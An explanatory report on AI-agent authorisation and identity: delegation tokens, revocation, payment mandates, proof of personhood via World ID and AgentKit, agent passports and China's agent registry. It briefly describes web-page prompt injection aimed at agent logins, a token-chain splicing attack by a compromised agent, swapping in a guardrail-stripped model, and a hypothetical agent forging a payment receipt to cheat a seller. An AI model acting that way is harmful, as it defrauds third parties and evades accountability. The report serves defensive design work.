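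Sweeney also deals with the many websites that don't support delegation. Alice would store her existing logins in a vault on a "delegation server". To buy tickets, her agent shows its delegation token to this server, which checks the permissions, contacts the shop with her login, and passes back only the shop's reply. The agent never sees the login, so hidden instructions on a web page can't trick the agent into revealing it.

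This protects Alice from her agent, but it does little for the ticket seller. The seller sees Alice's ordinary login, as it would if she had given the agent her password, and only the delegation server knows that an agent was involved. Sellers would see both identities only if they supported the protocol, which Sweeney leaves for the future. The delegation server also becomes an attractive target for thieves because it holds every login Alice has deposited.

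### Passing authority to other agents

Alice's agent might hire a specialist agent to compare seats. Forwarding Alice's token would give the specialist the power to buy, which it doesn't need.

With OAuth's token exchange, the first agent can instead ask the authorization server for a narrower token that lets the specialist read the seat map for ten minutes and do nothing else. The new token's `act` claim can contain another `act` claim, so the seller can follow the chain from the specialist to Alice's agent to Alice.

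According to Sweeney, the published token-exchange specification treats the older links in this chain as information only and doesn't require each link to have less authority than the one before. It also has a vulnerability that researchers call delegation chain splicing, which was disclosed to the OAuth group's mailing list in February 2026. If the specialist works for both Alice and Bob, an attacker who takes it over can submit Alice's token together with a credential from Bob's job, and the server may return a properly signed token for a delegation that never took place.

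In Sweeney's solution, the server checks that each new permission is a strict subset of the previous one and signs a receipt for each step that identifies both tokens and both agents. A service can follow the receipts back to Alice's original approval. The draft also recommends a maximum of five links.

This means contacting the server at every step, which takes time. Macaroons and Biscuits, two token formats that South discusses, let the holder of a token make a more restricted version without contacting anyone. These tokens suit fast-moving groups of agents but are much harder to revoke.

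Even if each token is narrow, nothing caps the sub-agents' combined authority when a server authorizes each sub-agent separately (Song, 2026). Three sub-agents that each hold a valid permission to spend $150 on Alice's tickets could spend $450. In Song's draft, the leading agent applies for all the tokens together, but something still has to keep a running total. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes a system called Bounded Agents that does this by tracking budgets and past actions over a whole session. The system's guarantees hold only if it processes requests one at a time.

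### Expiry and revocation

The simplest way to limit the damage from a stolen token is to make it expire soon. Sweeney recommends 15 minutes and allows at most an hour, so Alice's token is at the upper limit. But popular concerts have virtual queues, and if the queue takes two hours, the token will expire before the agent reaches the front.

The agent would then have to ask Alice again. It could do this through Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, a method related to OAuth. The server sends a request to her phone, and the agent waits for the answer. This works well for an occasional ticket purchase, but someone with dozens of agents would receive so many requests that they would soon approve them without reading them, a problem South calls consent fatigue.

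Revocation lets Alice cancel a token before it expires. This is easy if every use of the token passes through one server. Sweeney's draft requires the delegation server to cancel a token within one second of a request, and all tokens derived from it within five. But in the Alice example, the ticket seller checks the token's signature itself and has no reason to contact the issuer. It would keep accepting a cancelled token until it expired after an hour, unless the issuer published a list of cancelled tokens, the seller asked the issuer about each token, or the issuer sent alerts about cancellations.

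The OpenID Foundation is developing a system for such alerts, the Shared Signals Framework, but South describes revocation as "largely unsolved", particularly when agents have passed on restricted tokens without contacting a server. As a precaution, he suggests limiting how long a token lasts and how many times an agent can use it, which in Alice's case could be one successful purchase.

An agent may also hold authority from several people. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that keeps access open as long as one independent chain of permission remains valid. If Alice and Bob have both authorized the same specialist and Alice withdraws, the specialist can still access the seat map through Bob's permission. This seems right for Bob, though the specialist may still have whatever it learned while working for Alice.

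Revocation also can't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent bought the tickets at 12:15 and Alice revokes its token at 12:20, whether she gets her money back depends on the seller's refund policy.

### Signed payment mandates

A seller that admits Alice's agent still has to get paid, and the payment industry has its own protocols for agents. Two prominent ones, from Google and Visa, address different problems.

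South describes two signed documents that Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses as evidence of what the customer wanted. An *Intent Mandate* records the customer's instruction, such as two tickets for Saturday at no more than $150. A *Cart Mandate* records approval of a specific purchase, such as these two seats for $148. Alice can sign the Cart Mandate herself, or her agent can generate it if she authorized the purchase in advance and it exactly meets the Intent Mandate's conditions. If she later denies having ordered the tickets, the seller can produce both documents. But if her agent generated the Cart Mandate, it is not evidence that Alice ever saw the seats.

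Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is closer to Web Bot Auth. The agent's signature helps a shop tell a shopping agent that Visa recognizes from an unwelcome bot. The shop learns which agent has arrived and that it intends to browse or buy, but gets less evidence of the customer's exact instructions than AP2 would provide.

The two also differ in who has to enrol. For AP2, the shop and the companies that process the payment have to support the mandates, and Alice needs a credential that links her signature to her identity. Nothing in the mandates depends on who made or hosts the model, so a self-hosted agent could take part once the others had signed up. For Visa's protocol, someone has to decide which agents' keys shops should trust, and Visa is the natural candidate. A company with a million customers will find it worth applying to Visa for recognition. Alice, with one agent and one purchase,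 probably won't, and Visa may have no process for handling her application. She could use the protocol by sending her order through an approved company, but then that company would be vouching for her agent.

Alice may also be a new customer with no account at the ticket site. South describes another protocol, KYAPay, that combines verified identity information and payment details in a single token, so an agent can open an account and pay in one step.

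### Proposals and standards

Many of the mechanisms above are well established. The IETF published its specifications for token exchange in 2020, and for DPoP and structured permissions in 2023. The parts that deal specifically with AI agents are mostly proposals.

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and submission doesn't imply the IETF's endorsement. A draft lapses after six months unless its authors update it. Sweeney's July 2026 draft is an individual draft that no working group has adopted. Liu and colleagues' March 2026 draft was due to expire on September 17, 2026. In July, largely the same group submitted a broader draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which they intend as informational and not as a standard. *OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users*, which South cited in 2025 as a way to put both the person's and the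 agent's identities in a token, expired in February 2026.

One proposal, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), has got further. WIMSE, the IETF's working group on the identity of running software, adopted the draft and is continuing it under a new name. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change a great deal or never be finished. According to Sweeney, this draft also leaves the details of delegation to OAuth.

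The OAuth group added agents acting for users to its official programme in June 2026. In IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), a participant asks how to evaluate all of the AI drafts when there is "too much for one person to read". The Model Context Protocol relies on OAuth 2.1, a tidied-up version of OAuth that is still unfinished. The group plans to submit it for approval in December.

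A ticket seller that wants to accept delegated agents this autumn would therefore have to choose a draft and hope that customers' agents use the same one. Large sellers can presumably make agents adapt to them, while smaller ones will use whatever their payment or security company supports.

### Swapping the model behind the key

The seller's checks cover only keys and permissions, not the model. If Alice obtained her token while running one open-weight model, then deleted it, loaded another whose guardrails someone had removed, and placed the order with the same key, every check would pass. She could also switch models innocently, by installing an upgrade.

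Sweeney acknowledges the problem. Under his protocol, an agent can state which model it uses and provide a checksum, but the operator supplies both, and Sweeney tells services to treat them as "advisory policy input, not proof". The server must ask the user for consent again if the agent's operator changes, but his draft has no such rule for a change of model.

This problem is milder for hosted agents. A vendor can replace the model behind a product overnight without the seller noticing, but the vendor knows which model handled a particular order and can tell the seller. With Alice's agent, only Alice can provide that information.

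How much this matters depends on the permission. With Alice's token, the worst a bad model can do at the ticket site is buy two poor seats for $150, so the seller has little reason to care which model she uses. The choice of model matters more for the doctor's agent, because permission to read patient records allows both a competent diagnosis and an incompetent one. An agent with permission to message other customers could help them or defraud them. Narrow permissions are a good substitute for knowing the model only when the permitted actions can't do much harm.

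Hardware attestation would let a service check the model directly. It relies on a security chip, or a protected area of a processor, that contains a secret key from the manufacturer. When Alice's agent starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software and the model's weights. The ticket seller sends a random number, and the hardware signs a report containing the hash, the agent's public key and that number, which shows that the report is new. The seller checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and looks up the hash.

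This would fix two weaknesses. If Alice changed the weights, the hash would change. And if the agent's private key never left the hardware, she couldn't copy it onto ten servers. Blackburn and colleagues' design already includes hardware protection for agents' keys and a record of how each agent was attested.

The attestation report has to cover the program that uses the key as well as the weights. Otherwise Alice could load an approved model, leave it idle, and let a different one place the order. She would also need suitable hardware, which a home server may lack. Attestation is much easier within one company, because the company knows and controls the machines its software runs on. South notes that existing systems for identifying software depend on that knowledge and control.

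Even from a perfect report, the seller learns only which file is running. A hash doesn't show whether a model behaves well. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so the seller can't tell a harmless change that improves the agent's French from one that removes every guardrail. The seller would need a list of acceptable models, and someone would have to test each version and keep the list up to date. If sellers left that job to model developers, Alice would need a developer's approval after all.

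## Proof of personhood: showing that a distinct human stands behind an agent

The two-ticket limit in Alice's token applies only to her account. A tout could open 500 accounts, give each one an agent, and have each agent buy two tickets, and all 500 tokens would be valid. To stop him, the seller has to count people instead of accounts or agents.

Proof of personhood shows that a distinct living human is behind an account or agent, without necessarily naming her. It is much narrower than proof of identity. A seller might want to know whether a human is behind an agent, whether she has already had her share, or what her name is, and it can learn any of these without the others. In some countries, election officials dip each voter's finger in ink, which shows that she has already voted without revealing her name.

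Common checks differ in which of these facts they establish:

| What the seller checks | Human? | Counted once? | Identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | No | No | Rarely |
| Phone number | Weak evidence | No, because one person can get many | Sometimes, through the phone company |
| Passport, inspected in person | Yes | Mostly, though some people have two | Yes |
| Proof of personhood | Yes, at enrolment | Yes, if the issuer does its job | Not necessarily |

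### The Sybil attack

The tout with 500 accounts is carrying out what security researchers call a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "proof of personhood" to blockchain communities that wanted to hold votes anyone could join. Giving each account one vote would not work if one person could open many accounts for free. Blockchains had already tried giving influence in proportion to computing power ("proof of work") or money ("proof of stake"), and proof of personhood was meant to give every human equal influence.

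The problem long predates AI agents and extends well beyond blockchains. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on net neutrality. AI makes each fake persona cheaper to run and harder to spot. Adler and colleagues point out that AI systems can also solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, and can fake a selfie of someone holding a driving licence. Phone numbers and payment cards are poor substitutes for these checks because one person can get many virtual ones.

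Openly artificial agents have the same problem. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 1.6 million of them within days of its launch in early 2026, but nobody could tell how many people were behind them (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*).

### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose a *personhood credential*, which lets its holder show a service that she is a real person and reveals nothing else about her. The issuer, which could be a government, a charity or a company, must give each person at most one credential. The credential must work under a different pseudonym at each service, so that services can't link the holder's activity even if they pool their records with the issuer.

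Proof of personhood relies on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or break good cryptography. So enrolment has to depend on something that happened in the physical world. An issuer might accept a document that is hard to get twice, such as a passport. It might measure part of the body, such as the iris, and compare the result with the measurements of everyone already enrolled. Or it might let trusted members vouch for newcomers, though a person with two separate circles of friends could then collect two credentials. Since people can also lend or sell a credential, the issuer should make it expire soon or check regularly that the original holder still has it.

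Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one, because a single issuer would have too much power over who can take part online. But with several issuers, one person can get a credential from each and exceed limits meant to apply per person. If a ticket seller with a limit of four tickets per person accepts credentials from three issuers, someone who has enrolled with all three can buy twelve. The seller could prevent this by accepting only one issuer, but that would concentrate power again.

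Most of the proposal is about telling people apart from AI, but it also covers people who use AI openly. Adler and colleagues worry about agents that admit to being AI but claim to act for a user who doesn't exist. They imagine a marketplace where people's assistants post listings and negotiate deals. The marketplace could ask each assistant to show evidence that a credential holder stands behind it. If a holder ignores harm her assistant causes, the marketplace suspends her credential, and she can't verify another assistant there for some time. The marketplace could also discover that a dozen assistants bidding in an auction all belong to the seller.

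Verification might work even if it is voluntary. Adler and colleagues reason that people with honest intentions will verify their agents, so services will come to suspect unverified ones. Economists call this "unraveling". It depends on honest people being able to get a credential easily. Most of them don't have one yet, so an unverified agent probably just belongs to someone who hasn't enrolled. Around 850 million people have no official identity document, so a system based on passports would leave them under suspicion permanently.

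The credential shows that a human enrolled, but it doesn't show that a human is making the decisions now. Adler and colleagues give the example of a man who verifies one dating profile and hands it to an AI to run a romance scam. The credential doesn't prevent this, but it stops him from running a thousand profiles at once.

### How a site can count Alice without naming her

A zero-knowledge proof lets a seller recognize Alice on her second visit without learning who she is. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

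The standard classroom example involves a red ball and a green ball, otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. When he shows them again, you tell him whether he swapped them. Someone who couldn't see a difference would be right half the time, so their chance of getting 20 answers in a row right is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

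Adler and colleagues sketch a way to apply this to personhood. For Alice, it would go roughly as follows:

1. Alice enrols, and the issuer checks that she has no credential yet. Her phone generates a private key *k* and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to a list of valid ones, and *k* stays on her phone.
2. The ticket seller asks for proof and sends its own identifier, *s*.
3. Her phone combines *k* and *s* into a number, *N* = *H*(*k*, *s*), where *H* is a hash function like the one used in digital signatures. Cryptographers call *N* a nullifier.
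4. Her phone sends *N* with a zero-knowledge proof that *k* matches some key on the issuer's list and that *N* comes from that same *k* and from *s*.
5. The seller checks the proof and looks for *N* in its records. If *N* is new, the seller starts a tally for it. If not, the seller checks whether this person has reached the limit.

Alice gets the same *N* every time she visits this seller, so she can't pass for a new customer. At another site, *s* is different and so is *N*, so the two sites can't match their records. The calculation has to use her private key, because if it used the public key, the seller could repeat it for every key on the list and see which one gave *N*.

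In World ID, the best-known working system, a nullifier depends on the action as well as the user and the service, according to Docs.rs' *world id primitives*, which documents the system's code. Nethermind's *Nullifier Tracking* explains that someone who repeats an action produces the same nullifier, but a different action gives a different one. A seller could therefore define each concert as a separate action, so that buying tickets for Saturday doesn't use up Alice's allowance for Sunday.

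The cryptography hides Alice's identity only from a seller who has no other information about her. If she pays with a card in her own name, the seller can link that name to *N*. Adler and colleagues warn that sites can still track people through their browsers.

### World ID and AgentKit

World, formerly called Worldcoin, issues World IDs to people who let it scan their irises, offering a way to tell people from AI agents. Its co-founder Sam Altman also runs OpenAI, which makes some of the agents that are hard to tell from people. The research behind the idea also has ties to these companies. *Personhood credentials* lists OpenAI as an affiliation for three of its authors, including Adler and Hitzig, and thanks an employee of World's main developer, Tools for Humanity, for his contributions. The paper discloses Altman's two roles and states that its authors don't endorse World ID.

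In March 2026, World released a beta version of AgentKit, which lets people lend their World ID to AI agents. Two companies that accept it describe the process in their documentation, Exa's *World AgentKit* and Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity*. Exa sells web search to agents, and Browserbase rents them web browsers. To use AgentKit, Alice would do the following:

1. She visits an Orb, World's iris scanner, which checks that she is a unique human. She only has to do this once.
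2. She creates a *wallet* for her agent, which is a pair of keys that can also hold digital money.
3. She runs a registration command with the wallet's address and approves it in World's phone app. AgentBook, a registry on World's blockchain, now links the wallet to an anonymous number called a `humanId`.
4. When her agent visits a site, the site sends it a challenge containing the site's address, a random value and the time.
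5. The agent signs the challenge with the wallet's private key.
6. The site checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook, and finds the `humanId`. It can then check how much this human has already used.

The site ends up with a signature, a wallet address and a `humanId`, but not Alice's name or the model her agent runs. The agent needs only the wallet's key, so a thief who breaks into Alice's server could use up her allowance but would need her phone to register more agents in her name.

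AgentKit seems to work regardless of who made or hosts the agent. The prerequisites Browserbase lists are a wallet that can sign messages, an Orb-verified account, digital dollars to pay for sessions, and a common piece of software. Alice's home-made agent could meet all of them. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that in June World began supporting Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Hermes and OpenClaw through an interface called ToolRouter, which gives people who don't want to write code a simpler route. Hermes and OpenClaw are open-source programs that people can run on their own machines with an open-weight model, while Claude Code and Codex normally rely on Anthropic's and OpenAI's hosted models.

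Exa and Browserbase provide decent evidence that a service can treat a self-hosted agent better without information from a model developer, though the stakes so far are low. Exa gives each verified human 100 free requests a month at each of two services, shared among all of that person's agents. Browserbase upgrades verified agents to a browser that its bot-protection partners recognize. Unverified agents can still pay Exa for searches, and Browserbase gives them an ordinary browser. Deciding who gets these perks takes less confidence than deciding whom to trust with a customer's money or medical records.

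AgentKit also appears to protect privacy less well than the scheme with *k* and *N*. Exa and AgentLair (2026), a small company that uses AgentKit, both describe a lookup that goes straight from the wallet to the `humanId`, and neither mentions the site's name as an input. If every site gets the same `humanId` for Alice, sites can combine their records of her agents, even if she uses a separate wallet for each site. World has since released World ID 4.0, which generates a fresh proof for each service and single-use nullifiers, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. A version of AgentKit built on it might prevent sites from combining records this way.

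World claimed nearly 18 million verified people in more than 160 countries in March 2026, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. That is about three times the 6 million sign-ups it announced in July 2024, but only about one in 450 people worldwide. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) says World has struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up. Most of the people it has verified have probably never registered an agent.

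### A thousand agents, four tickets

Suppose a ticket tout registers a thousand agents under one World ID to buy tickets for a concert with a limit of four. If the seller applies the limit to each agent, the tout can buy 4,000 tickets. If the seller instead looks up each agent's wallet in AgentBook, it finds the same `humanId` for all of them and can limit the tout to four tickets in total.

World tried this on a small scale with 500 hats, limited to one per verified human. According to Unchained, agents found the online shop, applied a discount and completed the orders, and people who created extra agents couldn't get extra hats. Buyers in the US, Germany, Japan and the UK claimed all 500. The demonstration shows that the one-per-person limit works from end to end. It is a weak test of security, because few people would try hard to get a second promotional hat, whereas touts earn a living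 from extra tickets.

Charging a fee for each request wouldn't have the same effect. An engineer at the World Foundation, interviewed in DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, argues that agents that can pay can still hoard scarce goods, and that ticket sales need both a price and a limit per person. The argument holds at least for tickets, because a tout who expects to resell one for $100 more than he paid will pay a one-dollar fee to reach the front of the queue.

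However, the limit works only if the tout has no other way to buy tickets. Exa can let unverified agents pay because it won't run out of search results. If a ticket seller limits verified humans to four tickets but also sells to anyone with an email address, the tout will use email addresses instead. The seller would have to require a World ID from everybody, which would exclude nearly all of its customers, or set aside a share of the tickets for verified buyers. If it set aside 2,000 of 10,000 tickets, at four each, they would go to at least 500 people, but touts could compete for the other 8,000 as before.

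The tout could also use other people's credentials, since verified accounts are already bought and sold. To buy 1,000 tickets at four per human, he would need 250 willing people, which would cost more than 250 email addresses but is still possible.

Conversely, some honest buyers need more than their share. A school buying 30 tickets can't verify itself with an iris scan, so a teacher would have to use her own allowance, or the seller would need a separate process for organizations.

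### Rulings against iris collection

The count also depends on what the issuer is allowed to collect and keep. The Defiant reports that Kenya's High Court ruled in 2025 that World's 2023 collection of biometric data from Kenyans was illegal, and that Spain ordered the deletion of all iris data collected there. Snow reports bans or investigations in at least ten countries, and that World recruited many early users in poorer countries by offering cryptocurrency for a scan. Authorities have since lifted some of the restrictions.

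A seller can't reasonably demand a World ID where World can't scan people. Deletion orders create another problem, because an issuer detects repeat enrolments by comparing each newcomer's iris with some record of everyone else's. If it deletes the records of people in one country, those people could each enrol again and get a second allowance. The issuer could cancel their old credentials only if it knew which ones they were, and Adler and colleagues describe issuers that keep no link between a person and her credential, to protect her privacy. Credentials that expire after a few months would at least make the duplicates temporary.

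World plans to accept other evidence in future versions of AgentKit, such as passports with a readable chip. This would help people who can't or won't use an Orb. It would also give many people two ways to enrol, so to be sure of counting each person once, World would need to link her passport to her iris, which is more sensitive than holding data on either alone.

### When Alice's agent cheats someone

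Quotas are the easy case for proof of personhood, because the seller only needs to know when a person has reached the limit. Suppose instead that Alice's agent goes to a resale site that accepts anonymous agents as long as a verified human stands behind each one. Carol is selling two tickets there for $150. The agent sends her a forged payment receipt, and she transfers the tickets. She soon notices that no money has arrived.

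Carol complains, and the site looks up the sale. It finds *N*, the pseudonym that Alice's credential produces at this site, and knows that exactly one human was behind the agent. It can ban *N*, and this ban is much harder to evade than most websites' bans because Alice can't get around it with a new email address, wallet or agent. She would need another person's credential, or one from another issuer that the site accepts. The threat of losing access permanently might also have persuaded her to watch her agent more carefully.

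But Carol is still missing $150, and she can't sue *N*. Adler and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most proposals for making people answer for their agents depend on a victim being able to sue the principal, so the principal has to be identifiable, "which a PHC [personhood credential] alone does not achieve." The site might refund Carol with its own money or from a deposit it required from Alice beforehand. Otherwise, the credential helps Carol only by keeping the same human from cheating her on that site again.

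The site also can't usefully warn others, because Alice has a different pseudonym at every resale site and the privacy guarantee is meant to stop sites from matching them. With 20 resale sites that each accept three issuers, one person could start with a clean record 60 times. A single `humanId` that every site could see would allow a shared blacklist, but the sites could also use it to compile a record of everything an honest person's agents do.

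World wants AgentKit to become the "accountability layer" for agents that do business on people's behalf, according to Unchained. That description is fair for quotas and bans, but it overstates what AgentKit offers against fraud, because Carol needs somebody who can be made to pay.

She might still find Alice through payment records. If the agent had paid with a real card and then reversed the charge, the bank would know who the cardholder was. If it had paid in digital dollars, investigators could trace the payment to an exchange that keeps customer records. The proof of personhood adds little in either case.

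A court order to the issuer might not help either. Even if the issuer had recorded Alice's name next to her public key, it couldn't calculate *N* without *k*, which is on her phone. The designers would have to make the link between *N* and Alice recoverable from the start. For example, Alice's agent could attach her encrypted identity, with a zero-knowledge proof that the contents are genuine, so that only a court or some other trusted party could open it. This would give up the guarantee that nobody can trace her, and people would need to trust whoever held the decryption key, which in some countries would be the state. The issuer would also need to have checked Alice's name when she enrolled, because if it had only scanned her eyes, Carol would get a description of her iris instead of her name.

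## Agent passports and registries

Carol, whom Alice's agent cheated with a forged receipt, needs a credential that lets her trace the agent to a named owner. An agent passport can do this, because its issuer can record the agent's owner as well as its key. But many documents called agent passports don't name an owner, and some are more like a work history than an identity document.

### What a passport contains

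*Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF in August, gives a fairly complete definition of an agent passport. The passport contains an identifier, the agent's name, software version and public key, the issuer's name, the issue and expiry dates, a trust level and, optionally, a list of capabilities. The issuer signs all of this, so a service that has the issuer's public key can check the passport, and then the agent's signed requests, without contacting the issuer.

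An agent might carry a passport, a delegation token and a reputation record, which serve different purposes. The passport of Alice's agent would identify it as agent 42 and as the holder of a certain key. Its delegation token would permit it to buy two tickets for Saturday at up to $150 within the hour. Its reputation record might show that it has completed 119 of its 127 previous jobs.

Sharif also requires that an issuer be able to cancel one agent's passport without affecting its owner's login or other agents, so Alice's own login token can't serve as an agent's passport.

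The trust level runs from L0 to L4. At L0 the agent has no signed identity, or has signed its own passport. At L1 an issuer has signed the passport, and at L2 the service has decided to trust that issuer. L3 adds a check on where the agent's code came from and an automated security scan, and L4 adds an audit by a qualified person. Alice could reach L2 with her home-made agent if she found an issuer that the ticket seller trusts, but to reach L3 she would need somebody to examine her software.

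None of these levels depends on how carefully the issuer checked Alice's identity. The draft is also inconsistent about whether a passport has to name her. Its sample passport includes a principal, and one passage lists the principal as part of the minimum contents, but the list of passport fields omits it. An issuer could follow that list and produce a valid passport that doesn't help Carol because it doesn't name Alice.

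Passports have the same revocation problem as delegation tokens, and Sharif requires services to check for revoked passports only at L4. The sample passport is valid for three months, whereas Alice's delegation token lasted an hour, so someone who stole the agent's key could use the passport for much longer.

Few services are ready to check any of this. In April 2026 Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol and found that 99.4 percent had no cryptographic identity checks.

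### Passports that record a career

The Agent Trust and Execution Passport described in *ATEP* (Stone, 2026) is instead a record of an agent's performance. The marketplace where the agent works counts the agent's jobs, calculates its success rate, assigns it one of four tiers, then signs and issues the passport. The format has no field for the agent's owner.

Under the default rules, a new agent may only read web pages. It may click and type after 10 jobs, and log in to accounts after 50 if it also has a key pair. It may buy things only after 200 jobs and a manual review. Alice's agent, which she built to buy two tickets, would therefore have to do 200 other jobs first.

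The tiers also depend on how many jobs an agent has started, not how many it finished successfully. An agent that failed its first 50 jobs would still qualify to fill in login forms, and later failures wouldn't automatically demote it. A service would therefore learn little from the tier alone about how well an agent performs, but it can also see the success rate in the passport and refuse the agent. Stone advises platforms to treat records from elsewhere as advisory.

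A third document, *Open Agent Passport (OAP) v1.0.0* (2026), is mainly about permissions. Its passport combines an agent's identity with its capabilities. Software checks the passport before each action, then records the decision as proof. The three proposals share little besides the name, so a ticket seller that says it accepts "agent passports" would have to specify which kind.

### ERC-8004, a registry without named owners

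A registry is a list that others can look up, so the agent doesn't have to carry the whole record. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard from August 2025 for such registries on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Anyone can register an agent. The registry then creates a token, of the type used to trade digital art, that points to a file describing the agent and how to reach it. Two companion registries hold customers' feedback and the results of independent checks.

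The agent's owner is whichever blockchain address holds the token. That address may belong to Alice, to a company, or to a program that no person controls, and the standard doesn't require anyone to check which. The owner can also transfer the token. If Alice's agent built up good feedback over a year, she could sell its registration to a ticket tout, who would take over that history. Sharif forbids such transfers unless the issuer consents, but ERC-8004 has no issuer.

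| | Sharif's passport | Stone's ATEP | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it? | The agent itself, its owner's organization, a federation or a public service | The marketplace where the agent works | Nobody; anyone can register an agent |
| Must it name an owner? | Unclear | No | No, only a blockchain address |
| Can a service check it offline? | Yes, with the issuer's public key | Partly; services should reject records more than a day old | No, a service has to read the blockchain |
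| Who can cancel it? | The issuer | The marketplace | No issuer exists to cancel it |

Some researchers see the lack of a central registrar as an advantage. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) argues that people can copy and retire agents too quickly, on too many platforms that don't trust one another, for any single body to maintain a list of them. It proposes that each agent generate its own identifier from its key, and that this identifier be tied to a responsible human, a hash of the model, and a record of how the agent normally behaves, so that a service could notice if somebody swapped the model. An open registry can therefore include owners, provided that someone checks who they are and services require proof of that check.

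### China's agent-identity layer

China has built a registry that links every agent to a verified person or organization without revealing to any service which one. The main public account is *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, a July 2026 paper by people who built and operate the system. One of them runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the system and has a commercial interest in it. Outsiders can't inspect the system, so most of what follows relies on what its builders report.

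Three state bodies take part. The Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, runs a national service that verifies people's identities online. The State Information Center, a public institution under the national planning agency, keeps the records that link agents to people through a majority-owned joint venture. The China Internet Network Information Center, which administers the .cn domain, gives each agent an address that looks like an email address.

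The agents run on their owners' own computers, phones or rented servers, and no central platform hosts them. If Alice lived in China, she would bind her ticket agent as follows:

1. She opens the State Information Center's app, which sends her to the ministry's identity service. The service checks her face, and that she is physically present, and confirms who she is.
2. The ministry sends the center a confirmation that she is a real, verified person, along with a reference number, *R*. The center always receives the same *R* for Alice, but any other organization would receive a different number. The center gives her a pseudonymous identifier and never learns her name.
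3. Alice installs a connector, a small program from the center, on her server and links it to her identifier.
4. Her agent generates a key pair. The center registers the public key and issues a credential that ties it to Alice's identifier. The private key stays with the agent.

Alice goes through the face check only once. To add a second agent, she registers its key and gets another credential. If her first agent starts other agents through the same connector, they share its key, so a service can't tell them apart. For a company, the center checks the national register of organizations instead of a face.

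None of these steps involves the model's developer. The credential ties a person to a key, and Alice could run any model behind it.

The information ends up in two separate tables. The center's table links Alice's agent to *R*, and the ministry's links *R* to Alice. Finding the agent's owner takes both lookups, and each body can do only one. The builders call this *split-knowledge binding*.

#### Proof, trace and revocation

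When Alice's agent contacts a ticket seller that requires accountability, the connector uses the credential to generate a new proof for that call. The proof shows that a verified person is accountable for the agent, without revealing her name, her identifier or *R*. The seller checks the proof and keeps a record that later shows this agent made the call. Sellers that don't require accountability can accept calls without a proof.

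If the agent cheats Carol again, this time on a Chinese resale site, neither she nor the site can look up the owner, so she has to go to the police or a court. If the authorities take the case, they use the site's record to identify the agent and order the State Information Center to hand over the matching *R*. They then require the ministry to say whose number *R* is. The center still doesn't know Alice's name, and the ministry doesn't know which agent was involved. Only the authorities know both, and they can tell Carol whom to pursue.

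This is a real improvement on proof of personhood, which left Carol with a pseudonym that nobody could trace to a person. But it depends on the authorities' willingness to open a case over $150. The builders acknowledge that a victim has no other route, and they defend this by arguing that companies could also use any private way of unmasking owners to snoop.

Revocation also works through *R*. An authorized government agency sends a formal request to the center, which can then cut off Alice's agents without knowing who she is. Because each call needs a fresh proof, the cut-off takes effect at the next call to any service that requires one. The center could technically cut off agents without a request, but the rules forbid it. Although the system is finished, its builders haven't settled which agencies may make requests, how Alice could appeal, or whether a block cancels her existing credentials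 or only prevents new ones.

Services get much less power than the state. A resale site can block the address of the agent that cheated Carol, but Alice can then bind another agent, and the site won't know that the two have the same owner. Services also can't easily enforce quotas. If a tout bound a thousand agents, a ticket seller couldn't tell that they shared an owner, whereas World's AgentKit would show that they all belonged to one person. The Chinese system could presumably do the same by giving each owner a separate pseudonym for each site, but as described, it shows services only the agent.

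### What the builders concede

The division between the two agencies is institutional, not cryptographic. Each holds an ordinary lookup table, and both belong to the same state, so an authority with power over both can combine the tables for one person or for everyone. Law and policy require the center and the ministry to demand a valid order, but no technical control would block an improper one.

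The builders argue that two separate orders at least leave two sets of records. But they admit that no oversight body can currently combine the two logs, because whoever did so could identify people. An inspector could count the orders each agency received, but couldn't follow a single case from the agent to its owner. Neither agency notifies the person, since neither knows that it has helped to identify her. Abuse would therefore be somewhat harder to commit than with a single database, but not much easier to detect.

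Privacy from the State Information Center is also partial. Since *R* is the same for all of Alice's agents, the center can group them into one profile, and it would take only a single order to link that profile to her name. Companies can pool their records of an agent because its public address is the same everywhere. The system wouldn't give them the owner's name, but they may be able to work it out if the agent keeps booking appointments for one household.

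Binding is voluntary under Chinese law, so the pressure to bind will depend on how many services require a proof. Even when an agent is bound, the verified owner may be a straw principal, a stand-in for whoever directs the agent. People whom the face check wrongly rejects can't bind an agent.

The split does, however, protect people from companies. A platform that asks for everyone's identity card can leak or sell the details, but a ticket seller in this system doesn't have them. The ministry's table lists people and the center's lists agents, so a thief who stole only one table could not match people to their agents.

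The builders acknowledge that, on an unsympathetic reading, their design amounts to "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface." They consider it defensible only where courts effectively restrain the authorities who do the tracing, and they decline to say whether China meets that condition. Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, so China probably doesn't meet it in cases that matter to the state, though a dispute over two concert tickets is unlikely to be such a case.

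### The launch, and other Chinese schemes

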